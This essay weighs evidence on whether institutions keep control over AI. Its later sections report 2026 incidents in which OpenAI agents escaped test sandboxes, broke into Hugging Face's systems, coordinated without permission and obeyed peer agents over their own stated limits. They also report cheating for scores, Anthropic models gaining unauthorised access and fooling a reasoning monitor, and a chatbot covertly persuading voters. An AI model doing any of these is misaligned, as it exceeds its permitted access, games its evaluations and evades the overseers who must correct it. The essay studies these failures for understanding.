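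A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent must expect her future forecast to equal, on average, her current one. If she expected it to be higher or lower, she should change her forecast now. Learning the answer to a question can therefore be expected to narrow the gap between two such forecasters, in percentage points, only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

The institute's own measure, the *value of discrimination*, does not use percentage points. It compares how much two people disagree now with how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer, and it is positive if they can expect to disagree less. Disagreement here means what each person would gain by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right, with forecasts scored on a logarithmic scale. For two people who give catastrophe the probabilities *a* and *b*, this works out as:

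disagreement = (*a* − *b*) × log₁₀ [ (*a* / (1 − *a*)) ÷ (*b* / (1 − *b*)) ]

The logarithm makes the measure depend on the ratio between two forecasts as well as the difference. If the two people disagree about how likely a "yes" is, the measure combines their odds by taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

In the example, disagreement is 0.364 now, 0.008 after a "yes" and 0.589 after a "no". Expected disagreement after the answer is 0.473, so the value of discrimination is about −0.11. On this measure, the two forecasters should expect to disagree 30 per cent more once they know the answer. This is mainly because a "no" would cut the sceptic's forecast by more than half while raising the concerned forecaster's.

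Someone who wants to know the truth should still pay to have the question answered, because the answer would move both people a long way from their current views, whether or not it brought them closer together. A study of A and B could likewise be very worthwhile even if it left the two camps as far apart as before.

### Events that people read in opposite ways

People sometimes disagree about which claim an event would support. When the participants considered a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent, ten would have become more worried about catastrophe, eight would have become less worried, and four would not have changed their minds. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

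Participants also considered a scenario with two AI disasters within three years, the second much bigger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37 per cent. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17 per cent, below the group's starting point. Perhaps they came to think a disaster would frighten governments into acting, which would fit A, but individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent.

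Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people can make accurate forecasts of this kind, and that with 11 people in each group, chance could explain much of the ranking of questions. People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered them because governments had started to pay attention.

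Accurate short-term predictions would not show which account is right either. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts were less wrong about the speed of progress, but that is very little evidence of how well institutions repair their mistakes.

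### Rival forecasters who agreed about the next few years

A different group had a similar problem in July 2025, when people from both sides of the dispute over the speed of AI adoption attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They tried to find something about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, could not.

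That November, three members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a joint statement with Kapoor and Narayanan in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within ten years.

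Three members of the AI Futures Project, along with Kapoor and Narayanan, expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years. None of them would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight in 2029. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it any time soon.

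This agreement helps people writing policy, and the group went on to endorse independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on giving current AI control of critical systems. But if both sides expect the same events up to 2029, those events cannot show which side is right. Only a surprise, such as strong AGI in 2027, could favour one side before then.

The group said it was working on metrics that would distinguish the two futures before either arrived. Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped to start a related project without anyone from the AI Futures Project. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving AI agents a few long, messy tasks in the real world and studying closely what they do.

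Their first agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, although a person had to step in once when it couldn't find credentials it had stored. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review form. The task cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went to repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

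An experiment like this gives early warning of what agents can do, and Kapoor and colleagues advise app stores to prepare for a flood of automated submissions. The experiment cannot distinguish A from B by itself, because capable agents are likely under both. If fake apps then flooded the store, investigators could learn more by measuring how long Apple took to stop them and whether the solution lasted.

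Narayanan points out in a set of slides that AI can pass the bar exam, but that a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. Even a test of the work lawyers do would not show whether a court that relied on AI could still correct the AI.

### Five tests

Researchers can test A and B more directly by measuring how well institutions correct and replace the AI systems they use. The table below lists five proposed tests and the results we would expect under each claim.

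| Test | If A is true | If gradual B is true | If sudden B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a known error | Steady or falling | Rising, especially where offices rely most on AI | Much as under A until shortly before the loss |
| Cost of withdrawing a system | Stays within what governments will pay | Rises until no government will pay it | Affordable until AI systems can prevent withdrawal |
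| Whether explanation improves correction | Yes, for single cases and for faulty rules | For single cases, but less and less for rules | Yes at first, but a misaligned system may later give false explanations |
| Institutions' responsiveness as they need people less | Holds up where courts and elections work | Falls as people's work and taxes matter less | Little change beforehand |
| Persistence of outcomes no operator chose | They fade once somebody corrects the cause | They last longer and return after correction | Few signs until many systems fail or act together |

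The *time to correct a known error* should run from when a court, an auditor or the office's own staff identify the error until the office no longer makes it in anyone's case. If fixing one person's case were enough, Robodebt would have counted as corrected after the first successful appeal.

The average time offices take to fix an error can mislead, because it leaves out the errors they never fix. Suppose auditors find ten errors in a year, and offices fix six of them within two years, taking eight months on average, but never fix the other four, which are the worst cases. The share of errors fixed within two years, in this case 60 per cent, is a better measure than the eight-month average. Researchers would also need to track errors in work that does not involve AI. Government was slow to admit mistakes long before it used AI, so slow repairs support B only if repairs are getting slower,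 and slowing more where AI does the work.

An office can use a drill to estimate how hard it would be to withdraw a system. Suppose an office handles 100,000 claims a year and has its staff decide one claim in 20 by hand for a week, or about 96 claims. If each takes two hours, doing all the work by hand would take 200,000 hours a year, or about 125 caseworkers working 1,600 hours each. If the office employs ten, it would need about 115 more to manage without the system. Repeating the drill each year would show whether that shortfall was growing.

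However, a high cost of giving up a system is weak evidence for B, because governments may still be able to correct a system they cannot give up, as they did when they reduced coal smoke while still relying on coal. The cost of replacing a system with one that follows different rules is stronger evidence. Under gradual B, that cost should rise too.

An office could run a randomised trial to learn whether explanation improves correction. It might send full reasons to 1,000 refused claimants and a bare refusal to another 1,000, then have independent reviewers decide which refusals were wrong. If each group had 100 wrong refusals, and claimants given reasons got 30 overturned while the others got 10, the reasons would clearly have helped.

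Such a result would be a strong argument for giving reasons, and it would matter a lot to people who hold the near-term framing. It would do little to decide between A and gradual B, since both allow explanations to help individuals. The two accounts should differ on what happens when the reasons reveal a bad rule. If A is true, offices that give reasons should also change bad rules sooner than offices that do not. Under gradual B, this advantage should shrink over the years as fewer offices are able to make the change.

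Measuring *institutions' responsiveness* is the test closest to the argument for gradual disempowerment, and probably the hardest to carry out. A researcher could list policies that most voters want and count how many the government adopts within four years. Suppose the share falls from 60% to 40% in countries where AI has replaced people as the source of much work and tax revenue, and from 60% to 55% in similar countries where it has not. The extra fall of 15 percentage points would be evidence for gradual disempowerment, although the countries might differ in other ways.

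Even a high score could be misleading if AI assistants had changed what voters wanted. Researchers would therefore need to find out where voters' opinions came from as well as whether politicians followed them.

The last test concerns outcomes that no operator chose, such as the claimant's loss of her loan and tenancy after one system's mistake fed into the others. A regulator could follow 500 people after a benefits office withdrew a false fraud flag against them, and count how many were still being refused loans or flats a year later because of the flag. If only five were, the mistake was fairly easy to undo. If 200 were, correcting it at the source was not enough. If the number rose from year to year, that would favour gradual B.

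No single test would be decisive, and the five are not independent. If each gave a result twice as likely under gradual B as under A, and the results were unrelated, together they would favour B by 32 to 1. But a long hiring freeze could slow repairs, make withdrawal harder and leave nobody to answer appeals, even if AI had little to do with it. Then several bad results might be little stronger evidence than one. It would help if people on both sides wrote down their predictions before anyone collected the data, because they could make almost any result fit their account afterwards.

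### Why a sudden loss might give little warning

The column for sudden B looks much like the column for A, which follows from what the two sides agreed in 2025. If AI remains a normal technology until shortly before strong AGI, offices will keep correcting their mistakes, ministers will keep replacing bad models, and all five tests may look reassuring until a few months before the loss of control.

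A misaligned system could also hide the problem by accepting correction until it could resist, and until then its record would be as good as a safe system's. Even without such deception, an auditor who measures repair times once a year could easily miss a change that takes six months.

The five tests might also miss the signs. AI companies plan to use AI to automate their own research, and if they succeeded in secret, a benefits office would be among the last places where the effects appeared. For sudden B, the most useful evidence would come from inside the companies. It would show how much faster AI was making research and whether models tried to avoid monitoring. The METR question is a test of this sort, although a model that can avoid being switched off may have no tendency to do so. Asterisk's joint statement, which both sides signed, calls for companies to quickly give the public information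 about the latest capabilities, safety incidents and test results.

Forecasters can also check whether AI is progressing fast enough for a sudden loss of control. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the actual pace at about 70 to 90 per cent of what *AI 2027* predicted. That pace keeps the scenario's early stages plausible, but it is not evidence about whether a very capable AI would seek power or whether people could stop it.

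A quiet period would give little reassurance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the five tests would show a clear deterioration within ten years with 80 per cent probability if gradual B is true, 30 per cent if sudden B is true, and 5 per cent, as a false alarm, if A is true. If ten years pass without a clear deterioration, someone who began by thinking A and gradual B equally likely should now give gradual B about 17 per cent, while someone who began with the same even odds between A and sudden B should still give sudden B about 42 per cent.

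The absence of warning signs does not support sudden B, though, because it is still a little more likely under A. The warning period might also be longer than this suggests. In a footnote to the joint statement, the members of the AI Futures Project add that if AI took a long time to go from matching people at most jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs, it might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrived. Repair times and the cost of withdrawal could then start to rise while people could still act.

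## What has been observed so far

Nobody has run the five tests as designed. The evidence to December 2026 comes from court rulings, payroll records, experiments with chatbots and AI companies' accounts of their own failures. Most of it bears only indirectly on claims A and B.

### How long repairs have taken

The easiest test to check against past cases is how long an institution takes to correct a known error. In the table below, that time runs from when somebody first identified the error to when the institution gave up the practice or a court struck it down.

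| System | Who identified the fault, and when | When the practice ended | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | Government lawyers, December 2014 | November 2019 | Almost 5 years |
| Harsh recovery of Dutch childcare benefits | National Ombudsman, 2017 | October 2019 | About 2 years |
| Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's help | The agency's acting chairman, April 2025 | May 2026 | 13 months |
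| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city's own pilot, 2023 | 2023 | Months |
| England's exam-grading formula | Students and schools, August 2020 | August 2020 | 4 days |

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city had tried hard to make it fair and easy to explain. In a pilot on real applications, it still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others and chose cases no better than caseworkers did, so the city dropped it. The English formula replaced exams that the government had cancelled because of the pandemic. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it four days after students received their results.

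Repair time depended much more on who gained from the fault and what could replace the system than on how complicated the system was. Robodebt used simple division but took the longest to stop. The Australian government was counting on the money it recovered. In England, hundreds of thousands of families learned of the problem on the same morning, and teachers' grades were already on file as a replacement. Amsterdam's caseworkers had never stopped doing the job that Smart Check was meant to take over.

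These cases weakly favour claim A, because they show that institutions eventually withdraw bad systems, even ones that ministers have defended for years. We can't tell from them whether repairs are getting faster, because Smart Check was a pilot that nobody depended on, and a fair comparison with Robodebt would need a model that an office had relied on for years. The table also leaves out every fault that an institution is still refusing to correct, which are the faults claim B is about.

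### Young workers in exposed jobs

The argument for gradual disempowerment begins with institutions needing people less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in American payroll records. They followed the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do.

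There was no widespread loss of jobs in the sample. Employment grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

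AI probably explains part of this gap, but it is not yet clear how much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. The falls are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

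How the gap arose matters more for claim B than how large it is. Firms hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing them in unusual numbers. The benefits office lost its ability to work without AI in the same way, by not replacing caseworkers who left, and nobody had to decide that it should. If a firm takes on 19 per cent fewer trainees this year, it will have roughly 19 per cent fewer people with ten years' experience to promote in 2036, unless it recruits them from elsewhere.

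Firms could still reverse this by hiring again next year, while they have plenty of experienced staff to train newcomers. New technology has also often closed one way into work and opened another, as a supporter of claim A would expect. The study is therefore slight evidence for gradual B. It does not measure whether governments or companies have become less responsive to the people they need less, which is what the test would measure.

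### Covert and open persuasion

In the example of the state that lived on AI profits, companies used AI assistants to turn voters against regulation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

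For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or savings. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

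| Average shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In standard deviations (the typical spread of opinion) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| In support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (range −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (range 16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert arguments had so little effect partly because many participants never saw them. Across 92,308 conversations, 40 per cent of participants in that group never saw basic income mentioned. Even if all of the effect came from the other 60 per cent, their average shift was only about 0.057 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of what one open conversation achieved. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

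A company that wanted to steer voters would therefore do better to argue openly. Velez and colleagues point out that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. They mention the chatbot Grok. In May 2025, people noticed when it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

Five weeks into the experiment, only a third of the covert group had come across the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic subjects on the home page. Within three weeks the share rose to 60 per cent. A company that runs both an assistant and a news feed could do the same on any subject for years. Subtle influence may also work better when the user has already chosen the subject. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help,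 and both the text and the writers' own opinions moved towards the views the chatbot suggested.

AI can persuade people who are listening to it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran 18,978 conversations in which AI systems competed with laypeople, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems won reliably, even when the experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and stood to earn £1,000. The advantage seems to come from volume, since experts could, after coaching, match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

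In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) asks why nobody can point to the effects of persuasive AI outside experiments if campaigns and intelligence agencies have had it for months. The experiment on covert persuasion suggests that this is because most people rarely set out to discuss policy with a chatbot. Some persuasion campaigns may also have worked undetected.

The evidence on covert persuasion moderately favours claim A. The shift was small and may have been zero on the question about the monthly payment. An eight-week trial on one policy can't test most of the cultural part of the gradual argument, though, because Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems writing and selecting most of what people read.

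### What people hand over to a chatbot

People can also give up control of their own decisions without anybody trying to persuade them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how often this might be happening in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking jobs above wildlife against her own values. Or, short of time, she might submit a public comment that the chatbot wrote for her and that misstates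 her position.

A conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. A severe case might be a chatbot confirming a user's belief that the government was plotting against him, or a user constantly asking it what to do.

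Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe kinds, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

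Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, users had done something that did not fit their values, often sending a message the chatbot had drafted and regretting it soon afterwards. These figures are probably too low, since people seldom return to tell a chatbot that they were wrong to listen to it.

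Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talk about cannot fully explain the increase, but the study does not establish the cause. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people who do so may have changed. For instance, as models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people would have had reason to complain about them, and troubled conversations would have made up more of the remaining rated conversations.

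The ratings are also less precise than they seem. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, and two people choosing at random would come that close 62.5 per cent of the time.

The study is limited as evidence about society. It covered single conversations with one company's product and could not follow anyone from one week to the next. Its definition of disempowerment also excludes most loss of skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS doesn't count as disempowered. That is reasonable for an individual, but it leaves out the loss that would matter if the satellites failed. Bengio and colleagues say that the combined effects of many individual losses across society remain "highly speculative".

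The most useful finding for the dispute is that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their ratings fell below average only where they showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement. A refused claimant at least knows that something has gone wrong and may appeal, whereas someone whose chatbot has confirmed a false belief is more likely to thank it. A company that trains its models on what users like would then get the wrong signal. The researchers tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged the behaviour. The user ratings are slight evidence for gradual B, because they point to errors that nobody reports. The rates of such conversations are low enough to be expected under either claim.

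### AI agents that broke out of tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of isolated test environments and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

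These are the clearest cases so far of active loss of control, although the models at both companies were mostly trying to complete their assigned tasks. OpenAI attributes its incident largely to cheating by agents that looked for other ways to get a good score on problems that were very hard or perhaps impossible. Anthropic found that its models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task.

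The OpenAI incident provides much more evidence about AI networks. The company had meant its agents to work separately on separate tasks, but they began to communicate without permission, share their findings and divide up the work. Some stopped doing anything useful for their own task and instead collected access and information that might help the group. The incident is evidence that some AI systems will seek power, at least as a means to a score. It does not directly support the stronger claim, which David Thorstad disputes, that they would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

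The agents also gave one another permission to act. One agent described an action as unauthorised in its written reasoning and paused, but went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, told it to. It treated the other agent's message as an order, much as each system in the example of the benefits office, the bank and the letting agency treated another's mistake as a fact. The agent might have stopped if it had been working alone.

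Other agents did stop. Some declined to take part, some objected to particular tactics, and a few took steps to prevent the transfer of private data. AI systems in a network can evidently show restraint as well as spread misconduct, but in this case the restraint was not enough to stop the misconduct.

All of this comes from one incident at one company. Each of Anthropic's four cases involved a single copy of a model working alone, and the company found no attempt to coordinate or to hide evidence. The tests at both companies ran without many of the safeguards that protect ordinary customers. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT.

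### Who noticed, and when

People detected the activity and ended it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but it did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert led staff to begin stopping the tests.

They could have done so much earlier. A team at OpenAI had seen unapproved communication and internet access in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Fixing that problem happened to cut off the agents' communication, but the agents had restored it by 8 July. Under the fifth test, an outcome that no operator chose and that returns after a repair is a sign of gradual B. In this case, though, it is fairer to say that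 people repaired the wrong fault without knowing the other one existed.

Anthropic was slower still to detect its incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents within two days, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from seven months earlier in January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's staff halted all such tests within a day of learning there was a problem, so nearly all of the delay was in finding out.

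AI monitors may shorten that delay. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It has also told staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst of the first three incidents. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. This is at least one example of what Paul Christiano worried about, that a flaw in an agent might also blind the system monitoring it.

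The agents were easy to stop partly because they were running tests whose results no hospital or benefits office needed, which may not be true of future agents. OpenAI paused some training and in late August was holding back its largest planned run, but it could tolerate the disruption. If the same agents had been processing a country's pensions, the alert on 19 July would have started an argument about whether to switch them off.

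The incidents are modest evidence for sudden B over claim A. They involved unplanned cooperation among misaligned agents, which sudden B requires and claim A does not. The evidence is only modest because people caught the agents, and because claim A also allows for serious failures as long as institutions learn from them. Whether these two institutions have learned remains to be seen in 2027. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst case, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, which is a real improvement on about 80 per cent for the model involved but still far too often.

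### Capabilities that arrived early

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year before. The agents still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. On that evidence, they could not yet operate autonomously for sustained periods.

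This judgement was out of date within months. In July, OpenAI's agents pursued their aims for more than a week. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. One of them took place in January, before the report came out, but the report could not have covered it because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

An agent that keeps working for 34 hours can't necessarily do a task that takes a person 34 hours, and it may spend much of that time repeating itself without making progress. But an agent needs persistence more than reliability to cause harm outside its limits, because it can fail a thousand times with little consequence and one success can be enough.

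In their joint statement of November 2025, the two camps in the dispute over AI's speed forecast that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. During 2026, AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, and OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws. A defender of the forecast could say that people chose the conjectures, and that mathematics is easier for AI than experimental science because proofs can be checked. Expert reviewers also rejected the papers that agents wrote on open-ended research questions. Still, more than two years before its deadline, the forecast looks badly wrong, at least for discoveries that are easy to check.

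Both camps signed it, so its failure does not show that either was right about control. The failure does weaken one reason for dismissing sudden B, that the necessary capabilities were decades away. Someone who thought AI had a low probability of automating its own research before 2035 should probably raise that estimate, along with their estimate for a sudden loss of control. How much to raise them depends on whether success on easily checked problems carries over to the rest of research, and the evidence on that is still poor.

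Faster progress also reduces a regulator's control, even if the regulator works as quickly as before. If a regulator needs 18 months to audit a model and order changes, and the supplier replaces the model every six months, the office will be using a version three generations newer by the time the order arrives. That version may have lost the old fault and gained another. At that rate, an institution that took five years to end Robodebt would have had to deal with ten versions.

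The same progress can help auditors. If AI tools cut the audit from 18 months to three, the regulator would finish before the next version arrived. Capability alone therefore favours neither claim A nor gradual B. The outcome depends on the ratio of repair time to replacement time, which nobody publishes.

### Tests with no good data

There is almost no evidence on how hard it is to withdraw a system. The known cases of quick withdrawal are a pilot, an exam formula used once and a set of laboratory tests, all of which were easy to give up. Evidence from systems that tax offices, banks and hospitals have used for ten years would be informative, but there are no published drills to show how many staff it would take to work without them.

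There is also no good trial of whether explanations improve correction in real offices. The experiments on explanations mostly measured whether people accepted an AI's advice, not whether an agency overturned wrong refusals or changed a bad rule. Amsterdam's experience suggests that explanations may help correct rules less than their supporters hope. The city could explain its model, but it found the unfairness by counting whom the model wrongly flagged.

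Current data cannot show whether institutions become less responsive to people as they need them less, partly because no government yet depends on AI companies for most of its revenue. The payroll figures may show an early step in this process, and rentier states offer an analogy that political scientists dispute. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers lack methods for detecting society-wide effects of lost autonomy, so more data would not be enough.

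The agent incidents are the only detailed record of the *persistence of outcomes no operator chose*, and they cover a few weeks inside technology companies. There are no comparable figures for people who lost a loan or a flat because of a false fraud flag. The data probably exist in separate files at the benefits office, the bank and the letting agency, and none of the three has a reason to combine them.

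Some of these gaps may narrow after 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's postponed rules should require offices in the European Union to keep records of how their high-risk systems behave. Researchers could then compare repair times before and after the change, but only if someone starts recording repair times now.
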